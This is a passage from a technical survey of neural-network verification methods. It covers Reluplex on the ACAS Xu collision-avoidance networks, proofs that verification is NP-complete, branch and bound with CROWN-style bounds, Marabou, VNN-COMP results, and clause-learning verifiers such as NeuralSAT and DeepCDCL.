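Reluplex verified networks meant to replace the lookup table that ACAS Xu used to choose its advisories. The table took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

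Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table gives the outcome for each, where "clear" means the advisory "clear of conflict". Times and splits are totals over all the networks that Reluplex decided.

| Property | Outcome | Hours | Splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | holds on 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 | 1,522,384 |
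| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | holds on 1, violated on 35 | 23 | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear" | holds on 42 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | holds on 42 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | holds on 1 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | holds on 1 | 50 | 548,496 |
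| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timeout | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | violated on 1 | 11 | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | holds on 1 | 28 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | holds on 1 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of 171 queries, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5. Splits were nested at most 69 deep, while each network had 300 neurons, which means many neurons never needed a split. Even so, checking property 6 on one small network took more than two days.

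The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the developers judged the violations of property 2 acceptable. The violation of property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network involved.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs of one network, with five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. Three inputs were robust at every value. At each of the other two, the largest safe δ lay between 0.025 and 0.05. Running time depended heavily on δ. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

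These queries later became a standard benchmark. In tests that Duong and colleagues published in 2023, nnenum, a verifier that combines relaxations with splitting, decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries within 15 minutes each, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Such a proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for CNF formulas with three literals per clause. It also shows that the problem is in the class NP, meaning that a SAT answer can be checked quickly given a suitable hint.

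For the first half, they turn a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per Boolean variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Small groups of neurons imitate the logical operations:

- "Not q" becomes 1 − q.
- A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if none is.
- The output adds up all the clauses. It equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true.

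The query is then whether the output can reach the number of clauses. But the inputs of a network are real numbers, and linear constraints can only confine them to the interval [0, 1]. To exclude values in the middle, Katz and colleagues added ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input, with a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this test excludes nothing. At x = 2ε, for instance, both terms are zero and the test succeeds. The error is serious, because setting every input to 1/2 makes every literal 1/2, so that each clause sums to 1.5 and counts as true. The query would be satisfiable for every formula, including contradictory ones. They replaced the test with

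ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 = 0,

which holds only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this half differently in a 2021 journal version.

The second half also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the hint, since anyone can run it through the network. They did not show that some satisfying input can be written with a reasonable number of digits, and a hint of unlimited length cannot be checked quickly. Sälzer and Lange used the phases of the ReLU neurons as the hint, which takes one bit per neuron. Once all phases are fixed, linear programming decides the rest in polynomial time. In an extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they derived the missing bound from this argument. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial size, so a satisfying input of that size can serve as the hint.

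Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem is solvable in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, the network adds up ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) over all inputs and subtracts ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) for every clause with literals q1, q2 and q3. With inputs in [0, 1], it outputs n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. These are worst-case results and do not predict how long a query on a trained network such as ACAS Xu will take.

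### Did these solvers give up clause learning?

Duong and colleagues say that Planet and Reluplex both use splitting on demand to move the choice between phases out of the Boolean formula and into the theory solver. They argue that this sacrifices much of what makes SMT solvers fast, above all clause learning, theory propagation and restarts.

The description does not fit Planet. Planet represents phases as variables of a SAT solver, turns infeasible linear programs into conflict clauses, and infers phases from other phases, which is theory propagation. Because it learns clauses, a lack of learning cannot be the reason if it scales badly. A more likely cause is the time it spends solving linear programs, both to test assignments and to shorten clauses.

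The criticism fits Reluplex better, though not in every respect. Its bound tightening is a form of theory propagation, because it fixes phases without guessing. Splitting on demand is also compatible with clause learning, since it was designed to pass each split to the SAT solver as a clause. In practice, Reluplex had a simple search core with backjumping. Katz and colleagues do not mention storing clauses learned from conflicts, and they list more advanced conflict analysis as future work. A solver that backjumps without learning clauses can reach the same contradiction again in another branch. It is unknown how much this slowed Reluplex, because they did not compare it with a version that learned clauses.

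Katz and others later replaced Reluplex with a new solver, Marabou, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still builds on the 2017 algorithm to verify convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

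## Branch and bound without clause learning, from 2018

Reluplex could backjump after a conflict, and Planet learned clauses. Most of the faster verifiers that followed did neither. They used *branch and bound*, an optimisation method from 1960, to split the problem into cases and discard each case whose bounds ruled out a counterexample. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017; published at a conference in 2018) showed that Reluplex and Planet already fit this scheme.

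### Verification as minimisation

Bunel and colleagues add a final layer to the network that computes how far the output is from violating the property. The property holds if the minimum of this value over all allowed inputs is positive. Max-pooling units in the added layer can express "and" and "or", so one run can cover a property that Reluplex would have needed several queries for. Only the sign of the minimum matters, which allows a simple search:

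```
BranchAndBound(region):
    open = { region }
    while open is not empty:
        take a subproblem out of open
        if some tested input in it violates the property:
            return SAT
        if its bound does not rule out a violation:
            split it and put the parts into open
    return UNSAT
```

Verifiers differ in which subproblem they take next, how they split it and how they compute the bound. Most steps have a counterpart in DPLL(T).

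| DPLL(T) | Branch and bound |
| --- | --- |
| decision: guess a phase | branch: create one subproblem for each phase |
| current assignment | the splits that define a subproblem |
| theory check | bound on the output |
| conflict | pruned (discarded) subproblem |
| theory propagation | tighter bounds that fix a neuron's phase |
| learned clause, backjump | none |

The two-neuron network illustrates the last row if we strengthen the property slightly, to x5 ≤ −0.4. The property still holds, because the largest output is −0.5. But the triangle relaxation of the whole region proves only x5 ≤ 0, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on x3 first.

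| Subproblem | Upper limit on x5 | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| whole region | 0 | split on x3 |
| x3 active | 0 | split on x4 |
| x3 inactive | 0 | split on x4 |
| x3 active, x4 active | −0.5 | discard |
| x3 active, x4 inactive | −1 | discard |
| x3 inactive, x4 active | no allowed input | discard |
| x3 inactive, x4 inactive | −1 | discard |

A DPLL(T) solver could stop after four checks. It would check the whole region, check again after guessing that x3 is active, and check a third time after guessing that x4 is inactive. The third check fails, and a good explanation involves only x4, as in Planet's run on this network. The solver learns the clause (v4), drops the guess about x3 and makes x4 active, and the fourth check gives x5 ≤ −0.5. Plain branch and bound keeps no record of why a subproblem failed, so a failure in one branch never shortens the search in another.

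Better splits and bounds can make up for this. Splitting on x4 first takes only three subproblems. Recomputing the neurons' ranges after each split also helps, reducing the seven subproblems to five. When x3 is inactive, the new ranges show that x4 must be inactive too, so the verifier can discard that half without another split.

### The first comparison

Bunel and colleagues found the same effect on the ACAS Xu networks. One of their programs split on phases and used the triangle relaxation, as Planet does, but rebuilt the relaxation after every split. It clearly outperformed Planet, although it took 1.69 seconds per subproblem and Planet took 0.0015. Since this program did not learn clauses, its tighter bounds must have outweighed any benefit Planet got from clause learning on these networks. On the shallower collision-detection network, it was much slower than Planet and the other programs.

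Their best program split the ranges of the five inputs instead of the phases, and used fast approximate bounds to choose which range to halve. Choosing the range this way produced about a tenth as many subproblems as always halving the longest range. The program decided 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu queries within an hour each, whereas Reluplex decided 79.3% within two hours each.

Splitting inputs is inefficient for networks with many inputs, such as image networks. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore considers only splits on ReLU phases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports that such splits work on convolutional networks where earlier methods often failed.

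### Linear bound propagation

Rebuilding a relaxation with linear programming takes seconds even on a small network. *Linear bound propagation*, best known from the 2018 method CROWN, computes a bound with a few matrix operations instead. For a neuron with input z between l and u, it keeps the upper side of the triangle but replaces the two lower sides with a single line, y ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. It then works backward from the output:

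1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each undecided neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight.
3. Write the neurons' inputs as weighted sums of the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range gives the largest result.

In the two-neuron network, x3 has a negative weight and needs its lower line, while x4 needs its upper line, (x1 + x2 + 3)/3. Substituting both gives

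x5 ≤ (1/3 + α/2)x1 + (1/3 − α/2)x2 − α.

With α = 0 the limit is 1, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 1 it is 1/6, and with α = 2/3 it is 0, the same as the linear program's. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so a verifier can improve α with a few steps of gradient descent and stop at any time. These bounds are usually looser than those from an exact linear program because the verifier stops early. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used the tuned bounds inside branch and bound and reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time.

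### How a split enters the bound

CROWN can replace a split neuron with z or 0, but it cannot use the inequality that comes with the split. In the subproblem where x3 is inactive and x4 is active, x5 = x1 + x2 − 2, which reaches 1 over the full input ranges. This subproblem contains no allowed input, but both neurons already have a phase, so the verifier has nothing left to split. A verifier that uses only CROWN bounds would need a linear program to detect that the subproblem is empty.

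Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the missing inequality with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for moving a constraint into the quantity to be optimised. If x3 is inactive, its input z3 = −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 is at most zero. For any β ≥ 0, the term −βz3 is then zero or positive, and adding it to the right-hand side keeps the bound correct:

x5 ≤ x1 + x2 − 2 − βz3.

With β = 2, the right-hand side becomes 2x1 − 4, which is at most −2, so the verifier can discard the subproblem. A second multiplier for "x4 is active" can make this bound arbitrarily low, which proves that the subproblem is empty.

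As with α, any permitted β gives a correct bound, and gradient steps improve it. Wang and colleagues proved that the best values of α and β give exactly the linear program's bound, provided the ranges of the intermediate neurons stay fixed. Their method can also tune those ranges, which can make its bounds tighter than the linear program's.

The main advantage is speed. A graphics processor (GPU) can run the same matrix operations for many subproblems in one batch, whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to parallelize this way. The table shows averages over 100 robustness queries on a small image network, with a one-hour limit per query. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split.

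| Bounds | Splitting rule | Subproblems | Time | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| *Fast and Complete* | its own | 119,523 | 695 s | 17% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 208,018 | 118 s | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN processed about 2,250 subproblems per second and the linear-programming version about 0.4. The subproblem counts do not measure how much looser β-CROWN's bounds were, because the linear-programming version timed out on a third of the queries. On a deeper network in the same test, β-CROWN even needed fewer subproblems than the linear-programming version (205 compared with 401).

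The verifier α,β-CROWN, named after the two sets of multipliers, builds on this method. Its developers have since added support for other activation functions, mixed-integer programming for small networks, and *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints, some of which the verifier derives from its own search.

### Marabou

Marabou, the direct successor to Reluplex, stayed closer to DPLL(T). It began in 2019 as a new implementation of the Reluplex algorithm, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that has replaced most of that implementation. The current version still searches over phases with a theory solver, and it runs a CROWN-style analysis at every step.

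Marabou replaces Reluplex's repairs with a procedure called DeepSoI, which adds up how far the current values are from satisfying all the ReLU constraints and tries to bring this sum to zero with partly random steps. If it fails, Marabou splits on the neuron that it estimates has the largest effect on the sum. DeepSoI extends the sum of infeasibilities, which King, Barrett and Dutertre had computed over violated bounds to choose simplex pivots.

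Marabou 2.0 also never adds equations during the search. Before the search starts, it introduces a variable a = y − z with a ≥ 0 for each ReLU y = max(0, z), so "active" becomes the bound a ≤ 0 and "inactive" becomes the bound y ≤ 0. This is the fixed-matrix design of the 2006 SMT solvers, and Wu and colleagues found that it more than halved the running time of the simplex engine.

Users can give Marabou arbitrary constraints as well as standard network files. Researchers used this to check Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computing clusters. They asked whether a user could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that this was impossible for most of the job profiles examined and found counterexamples for some.

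Even Marabou, which descends from an SMT solver, lacked full clause learning. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described adding it as an ongoing effort. Marabou still came second in the 2023 competition, ahead of all other tools that ran without a GPU.

### Why leave out clause learning?

Clause learning is sequential because each conflict produces a clause that determines where the search goes next, so the solver must finish one check before choosing another. Branch and bound produces independent subproblems that a GPU can process together. For the property x5 ≤ −0.4, the DPLL(T) run needed four checks in a row. Branch and bound needed seven, but a GPU could run them in three rounds of one, two and four.

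A useful clause also requires a short explanation, which a bound does not directly provide. Each split changes the lines that replace later neurons, and the final bound combines all these effects. A verifier could find out that the phase of x3 did not matter in the example by computing another bound with x3 undecided, but it could spend that time on a new subproblem. Without such tests, the only safe clause negates every split, and it excludes only a combination that branch and bound would never revisit anyway.

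These reasons explain the design, but clause learning might still have helped. Wang and colleagues did not test a version of their verifier that learned clauses.

### VNN-COMP

The annual competition VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, is the broadest comparison of these tools. Each *instance* has a network, a property and a time limit, and a *benchmark* is a set of related instances. Networks come in the ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB, whose first version was a subset of the SMT-LIB language. Version 2.0, introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks.

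The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and each team chooses whether its machine has a GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools have received no bonus for speed in the last two years. A benchmark belongs to the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

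The table shows the top seven tools in the regular track. The 2025 scores come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and use the stricter of that year's two ways of checking counterexamples.

| Place | 2025 (7 tools, 16 benchmarks) | 2026 (13 tools, 24 benchmarks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | α,β-CROWN, 1,566.9 | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 |
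| 2 | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT, 1,228.4 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 |
| 4 | CORA, 987.2 | NeuralSAT, 1,725.5 |
| 5 | NNV, 796.4 | NNV, 1,149.5 |
| 6 | nnenum, 740.3 | CORA, 1,055.5 |
| 7 | SobolBox, 593.3 | Bright, 1,000.5 |

In both years the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. Vibecheck also combines them. Its developers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write it over two months. On ACAS Xu, the top three tools of 2026 each decided all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds, whereas Reluplex had needed hours for some of them.

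### NeuralSAT's fourth place

NeuralSAT, which learns clauses, fell from second to fourth place, but this does not show that clause learning works poorly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team entered the same version of its code in both years, so the fall came from changes in the competitors, the benchmarks and the checking of answers.

NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT in 2026 only because of penalties for incorrect answers. The organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples. Of these, 86 were on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where NeuralSAT solved 89% of the instances but scored zero. Without those 86 penalties, its total would have been about 1,815, just above PyRAT's. NeuralSAT also proved more properties than PyRAT, 1,639 compared with 1,586.

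Many instances need little or no search. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, only looks for counterexamples and computes CROWN bounds, without splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, almost half as many as α,β-CROWN's 3,164.

One benchmark should suit clause learning especially well, because its networks encode random Boolean formulas with three literals per clause. NeuralSAT solved all 100 instances, but so did α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright. The formulas have at most 100 variables, which may be too few to show a difference between the methods.

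The tools also differ in their bounds, splitting rules, attacks and tuning, and any of these could outweigh the effect of learned clauses. Measuring that effect requires running the same verifier with and without learning, as Bayardo and Schrag did for Boolean formulas in 1997.

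## Clause learning returns to network verification, 2023 to 2026

NeuralSAT, the 2023 verifier by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, combines a clause-learning search over ReLU phases with the fast bounding methods of branch-and-bound tools. Several later verifiers also learn from refuted cases, and some keep what they have learned for the next query. Most of the published experiments changed several things at once, so they provide less evidence about the effect of clause learning than their headline numbers suggest.

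### NeuralSAT's search

NeuralSAT gives every hidden neuron a Boolean variable for its phase. The initial formula contains only clauses such as (v3 ∨ ¬v3), which are true under every assignment, so unit propagation cannot derive any assignments at first. The Boolean part of the solver gets all its information about the network from clauses it learns during the search.

Two attack methods first look for a counterexample, one by random sampling and one by following gradients. If both fail, NeuralSAT repeats these steps:

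1. Unit propagation applies the learned clauses to the current phases.
2. A linear program tests whether the fixed phases, the input ranges and the output constraint can hold together. If they can and every neuron has a phase, the answer is SAT.
3. The linear program narrows the input ranges, and linear bound propagation then computes new ranges for the hidden neurons and the output.
4. If the output range rules out a violation, there is a conflict. Otherwise, every undecided neuron whose range lies on one side of zero receives the matching phase.
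5. After a conflict in any step, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backjumps. If there was none, it estimates how much each possible split would improve the output bounds, picks a neuron and guesses its phase.

Step 4 is theory propagation. In Dutertre and de Moura's tests on general linear arithmetic, finding every implied atom took too much computation. In a network, bound propagation already computes the ranges of the hidden neurons to bound the output, so checking their signs adds little work. Duong and colleagues measured an average overhead of about 4%.

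On the two-neuron network with the property x5 ≤ 0, NeuralSAT needs four rounds.

| Round | Phases set | Bounds | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | x5 ≤ 1 | guess x4 inactive, level 1 |
| 2 | x4 inactive | x5 ≤ −1 | learn (v4), return to level 0 |
| 3 | x4 active | input of x3 is at least 0.5, x5 ≤ 0.5 | infer that x3 is active |
| 4 | both active | linear program has no solution | learn (¬v4), answer UNSAT |

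In round 3, NeuralSAT infers the phase of x3 from that of x4 alone, which is why the last clause doesn't mention v3.

NeuralSAT also restarts, by default after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds, and then splits on the neurons in a different order.

### What the restart experiment measured

To test this search, Duong and colleagues generated 42 variants of an image-classification network for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. They discarded problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT had 30 minutes for each of the remaining 60 problems. It solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Restarts also reduced the median number of decisions by 9%.

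Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measured the value of restarts, not learning. Duong and colleagues argue that a restart without learned clauses would only rerun the verifier with a different random seed and would help little, but they did not test this. A different order of splits can shorten a search considerably even if the solver keeps nothing from the earlier search, which was the original argument for restarts in SAT solvers. Testing a version that restarts but discards its clauses would show how much of the gain from 38 to 58 depends on learning.

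α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems and MN-BaB solved 47, and neither learned clauses at the time. Over all five benchmarks in the study, α,β-CROWN decided 585 problems and NeuralSAT 547. Part of that gap may be due to tuning, since α,β-CROWN's developers had adjusted about ten parameters for each benchmark and NeuralSAT ran with one configuration throughout.

Duong and colleagues also compared NeuralSAT with Marabou, which searches over phases but did not learn clauses. They credited learning for NeuralSAT's better results on large networks, but Marabou could not handle those networks, and NeuralSAT had the advantage of computing bounds on a GPU. On the two benchmarks that both tools could run, NeuralSAT and the 2021 version of Marabou performed almost equally. Each decided 184 ACAS Xu queries, and on the digit-recognition networks NeuralSAT decided 57 and Marabou 55.

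### How much does a 16-literal clause exclude?

Duong and colleagues support their explanation by counting the assignments that a learned clause blocks. Their largest network has 62,464 neurons, and the clauses learned on it had 16 literals on average. A clause of that length leaves the phases of the other 62,448 neurons open, so it blocks 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments. They conclude that the savings from clause learning grow combinatorially with the size of the network.

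The number is correct, but it doesn't measure savings. A 16-literal clause excludes one in 2¹⁶ (65,536) assignments, whatever the size of the network. Plain branch and bound excludes just as many when it discards a subproblem with 16 splits. The clause's saving is the number of additional subproblems the search would have had to check without it.

Suppose a verifier splits on the same 20 neurons in the same order in every branch, which produces about a million final cases. A 16-literal clause over these neurons excludes 16 of them. How much work that saves depends on where the neurons come in the order:

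- If they are the first 16, all the excluded cases lie below the one subproblem that the verifier has just discarded, so the clause saves nothing.
- If they are the last 16, the excluded cases lie in 16 different branches. The verifier has refuted one of them, and the clause saves the other 15 checks.
- A clause over only the last four neurons would save 65,535 checks.

Adding 60,000 neurons that never need a split would not change any of these numbers. Resolution can combine several long clauses into a shorter one, so learned clauses may save more together than separately. To find out how much, one would have to count how often learned clauses forced a phase or closed a branch.

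### VeriStable: learning between batches

In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) make clause learning less sequential in VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems and processes up to 4,000 of them at once. After each batch, it collects the new clauses and applies them to the next batch through unit propagation.

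When VeriStable splits a subproblem, it puts both halves on the list, so it never has to backtrack but loses the benefit of backjumping. Subproblems in the same batch cannot use each other's clauses, so some may repeat a failure that a sequential solver would have avoided.

VeriStable's second addition, *stabilisation*, spends extra time on finding neurons whose phase is already determined. It describes each undecided ReLU y = max(0, z), whose input lies between l and u, with a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

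- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ ua
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The second line forces y = 0 when a = 0, and the third forces y = z when a = 1. An optimisation package then searches for tighter bounds on the inputs of up to 64 neurons, starting with those that have a bound close to zero. In the paper's example, bound propagation puts the input of one second-layer neuron between −0.16 and 0.9. The optimiser raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is active and needs no split.

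Duong and colleagues tested the additions on 51 difficult problems with digit-recognition networks, with a limit of 15 minutes each.

| Configuration | Solved, of 51 | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| with stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| with batches | 14 | 713 s |
| with batches and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| with batches and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| with all three | 48 | 330 s |

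Stabilisation by itself let the verifier solve only two more problems, but it let the verifier solve 24 more when working in batches. Stabilisation makes the search tree narrower, so a batch of fixed size covers more of it. All six configurations learned clauses, so this experiment again does not measure what learning contributed.

α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the 51 problems and MN-BaB solved 20. The selection worked against both tools, because Duong and colleagues had removed every problem that one of the two could solve within 200 seconds.

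### DeepCDCL: shortening clauses in the background

The example with 20 neurons shows why clause length matters, but Planet had to interrupt its search to shorten each clause. *DEEPCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead shortens clauses in separate threads.

The verifier uses Z3 as its SAT solver and Marabou to check subproblems. When Marabou refutes a subproblem, the search thread adds the subproblem's list of phases to a shared pool and continues. An analyser thread takes the newest list and shortens it with elastic filtering, the method Planet used. It then publishes the resulting clause, which all search threads pick up at the start of their next round.

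Elastic filtering can also fail, because Marabou sometimes refutes a case that a single linear program cannot. Filtering would then add one phase after another without ever reaching a contradiction. DeepCDCL therefore tests all the phases together first, and skips filtering if the linear program still has a solution.

Liu and colleagues ran DeepCDCL and Marabou with 20 threads each. DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries and two more SAT queries than Marabou, apparently on the ACAS Xu networks. On digit-recognition networks, it solved four more UNSAT queries but six fewer SAT queries. Liu and colleagues explain that a DeepCDCL thread that enters a region without counterexamples stays there until it has refuted the whole region, while Marabou's threads spread over more of the search space.

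One search on a network with two layers of 256 neurons shows how short clauses can help. Marabou explored 179 subproblems, and DeepCDCL explored 17. With a, b and c standing for "active" phases of three neurons, the search went as follows:

1. DeepCDCL learned (¬a) and (a ∨ ¬b), which together make b false.
2. With b inactive, Marabou's bounds showed that c must be inactive as well.
3. DeepCDCL then learned (a ∨ c). Since both a and c were already false, the query was UNSAT.

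This is the clearest published example of clause learning shortening a search on a trained network, but Liu and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it does not show how often clauses this short occur. The overall comparison is harder to interpret because DeepCDCL also split the input ranges a limited number of times and used a simplified version of Marabou's data structures, and the paper has no test with learning switched off. Splitting the inputs is very effective on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, and could explain much of the improvement there.

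### Clauses as cutting planes

α,β-CROWN now also reuses refuted cases. BICCOS, a method from 2024, turns discarded subproblems into cutting planes. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues list it among the techniques that α,β-CROWN used in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, so the winner in both years was not a pure branch-and-bound tool without any memory of its failures.

A clause is easy to translate into a linear constraint. At least one of its literals must be true, so their 0–1 values must add up to at least 1. If a3 and a4 are the 0–1 variables for the phases of x3 and x4, the clause (¬v3 ∨ v4) becomes (1 − a3) + a4 ≥ 1, or a3 ≤ a4. The inequality can tighten a bound before either phase is known, whereas a SAT solver can use the clause only when one of them is known. A verifier can also use a multiplier like β to include the inequality in the bound computation on a GPU.

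Short clauses are just as important here. On the two-neuron network, the triangle relaxation proves x5 ≤ 0 but not the property x5 ≤ −0.4. The point that gives x5 = 0 allows a3 = a4 = 1/2, which satisfies every clause containing both variables, so even cutting planes from all four refuted combinations would leave the bound at 0. The shorter clause (v4) becomes a4 ≥ 1, which forces x4 = x1 + x2 − 1 and lowers the bound to −0.5. This proves the property without another split.

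### Reusing conflicts in the next query

Many applications require a long series of similar queries about one network. To find the largest region in which a prediction is stable, for example, a program tests one radius after another. Most verifiers solve each query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues keep the conflicts from earlier queries and reuse them when a new query *refines* an old one. A query (X₂, Y₂) refines (X₁, Y₁) if both concern the same network, X₂ lies inside X₁, and Y₂ lies inside Y₁.

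**Theorem.** If a set of phases is contradictory for a query, it is also contradictory for every refinement of that query.

**Proof.** Suppose the phases were possible in the refined query. Then some input x in X₂ would produce them with f(x) in Y₂. But x is also in X₁ and f(x) is also in Y₁, and the network has not changed, so the phases would be possible in the original query too. This contradicts the assumption.

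The theorem does not hold in the other direction. On the original region of the two-neuron network, x3 cannot be inactive while x4 is active. But if x1 could be as large as 3, the input x1 = 3, x2 = 0 would produce these phases and an output of 1, which violates x5 ≤ 0. A solver that kept all four clauses from the first query would answer UNSAT without searching the new region, although the property is false there.

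This restriction determines which queries produce reusable conflicts. After an UNSAT answer, the search for a radius moves to larger radii, where the conflicts from that query may not hold. The useful conflicts come from queries that ended with a counterexample or a timeout, because the search then moves to smaller radii, where those conflicts still hold. The solver can therefore reuse work from queries that refuted many cases without completing a proof.

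Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou, using CaDiCaL to store the conflicts as clauses. After Marabou computes the bounds for a subproblem, CaDiCaL checks the subproblem's phases against the stored clauses. If CaDiCaL finds a contradiction, Marabou discards the subproblem. Otherwise, CaDiCaL returns further phases that must hold.

They tested three tasks:

- *Robustness radius*: find the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 images of handwritten digits.
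- *Input splitting*: prove stability conditions for a neural network that controls a docking spacecraft. When a query times out, the program halves the input region, and both halves inherit the conflicts. The test covered the 491 queries that needed at least one such split.
- *Explanation*: find a small set of input features that guarantees the network's classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could use, and the results cover these 70.

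| Task | Measure | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts stored per task | Times a conflict had an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness radius | mean time | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| | solved | 160 | 185 | | |
| Input splitting | mean time | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| | solved | 489 | 491 | | |
| Explanation | mean number of features | 848.5 | 844.2 | 92.1 | 2.3 |

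Reuse made the explanations only about 0.5% smaller, although after the first 20 seconds the version with reuse tended to find small explanations sooner. On the other two tasks, reuse cut the running time by 26% and 48%.

Both versions are built on Marabou, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of learned conflicts than the comparisons between whole verifiers. However, it measures the effect of reusing conflicts between queries, not of learning them within one query. The implementation does not try to find minimal conflicts. If a conflict lists every split that led to a subproblem, it cannot help again in the same search, because every other branch differs in at least one of those splits. It can help in a later query that reaches the same combination of splits, even in a different order.

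The time for input splitting nearly halved with conflict reuse, which is surprising given that there were fewer than two effects per task. This is possible because one early contradiction can remove a large part of a search tree. But Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou to keep the encoded network in memory between queries. If only the version with reuse benefited from this change, some of the speedup came from the change rather than from reusing conflicts.

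### Compressed networks

The theorem requires the network to stay the same, but developers often compress a network before they install it on a small device. *Quantisation* rounds the weights, and *pruning* removes connections or neurons. Either can invalidate an old conflict. *MUC-G4* presents a method that tests the old conflicts on the new network and keeps those that still hold.

While verifying the original network, the method reduces each refuted list of phases to a minimal explanation, here called a *minimal unsatisfiable core*. It then uses a linear program to check each core on the compressed network. If all the cores are still contradictory, the property also holds for the compressed network, because the cores together cover every combination of phases. If a core is no longer contradictory, the method searches only the cases that contain it. If the original query had a counterexample,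 the method starts near that counterexample instead.

On the two-neuron network, the cores are "x4 inactive" and "x4 active". Suppose quantisation changes the weights of x3 from −0.5 and 0.5 to −0.4 and 0.4:

- If x4 is inactive, x5 = −x3 − 1, which is still at most −1.
- If x4 is active, x5 is at most 1.4x1 + 0.6x2 − 3, and this never exceeds −0.4.

Two checks are therefore enough to prove x5 ≤ 0 for the new network.

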